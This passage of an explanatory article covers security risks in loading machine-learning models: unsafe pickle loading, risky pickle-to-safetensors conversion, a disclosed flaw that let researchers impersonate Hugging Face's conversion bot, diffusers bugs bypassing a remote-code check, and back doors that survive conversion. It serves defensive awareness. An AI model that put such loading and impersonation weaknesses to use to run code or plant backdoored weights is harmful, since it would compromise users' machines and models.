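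Most pickles do not need unrestricted loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model that weights-only loading would reject by default. Pickle-only repositories make up 21% of popular repositories, so if the same share applied to all of them, about 3% of popular repositories would be affected. But the 219 affected repositories in the sample had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

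Many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. Together they had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but the count doesn't show which file people loaded. The transformers library loads safetensors by default when both are available, but a program can still load the pickle by specifying its name. Some modified versions of models such as DeepSeek-R1 also come with a pickle that stores the training settings. Someone who only wants to run the model shouldn't need to open that file.

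### The risks of converting old models

Converting a pickle to safetensors requires reading the pickle, which runs any malware in it if the converter uses Python's ordinary loader. Dahlgren and colleagues found this problem in the safetensors project's own conversion script. The instructions described the converted file as safe but did not warn that the conversion might be unsafe. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. The auditors counted the problem as resolved, although a user who confirmed could still run the malware.

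Hugging Face also ran a bot, SFconvertbot, that converted other people's models to safetensors. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a vulnerability in this service in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*. Its researchers had built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that an attacker could have used this to propose changes to other people's repositories in the bot's name and replace their models. Repository owners would have had little reason to distrust these proposals, because the bot's job was to make models safer.

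Converting a pickle to safetensors is safer with weights-only loading on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. Weights-only loading works for files of plain weights. Some pickles, such as those of many YOLO models, store the whole model as Python objects, so the converter needs the library's code and may need extra permissions to load them. The converted file contains only the weights, so users still need the library to run the model.

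### What a safe loader leaves unreviewed

A safe loader covers only the weights file. If the model comes with its own Python code, someone still has to read that code. Users also depend on the library to run it only with their permission. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, which had about seven million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that a malicious repository could exploit the flaws to run code despite the trust_remote_code check.

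A safe loader does not remove a back door from a model's weights, and converting the model to safetensors copies the back door into the new file. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* describes safetensors as the safest format, but also advises people to run models from unknown developers in a sandbox. The sandbox limits what malicious code can reach if it runs, whether it came from the model file, an accompanying script or a compromised release of the loader.
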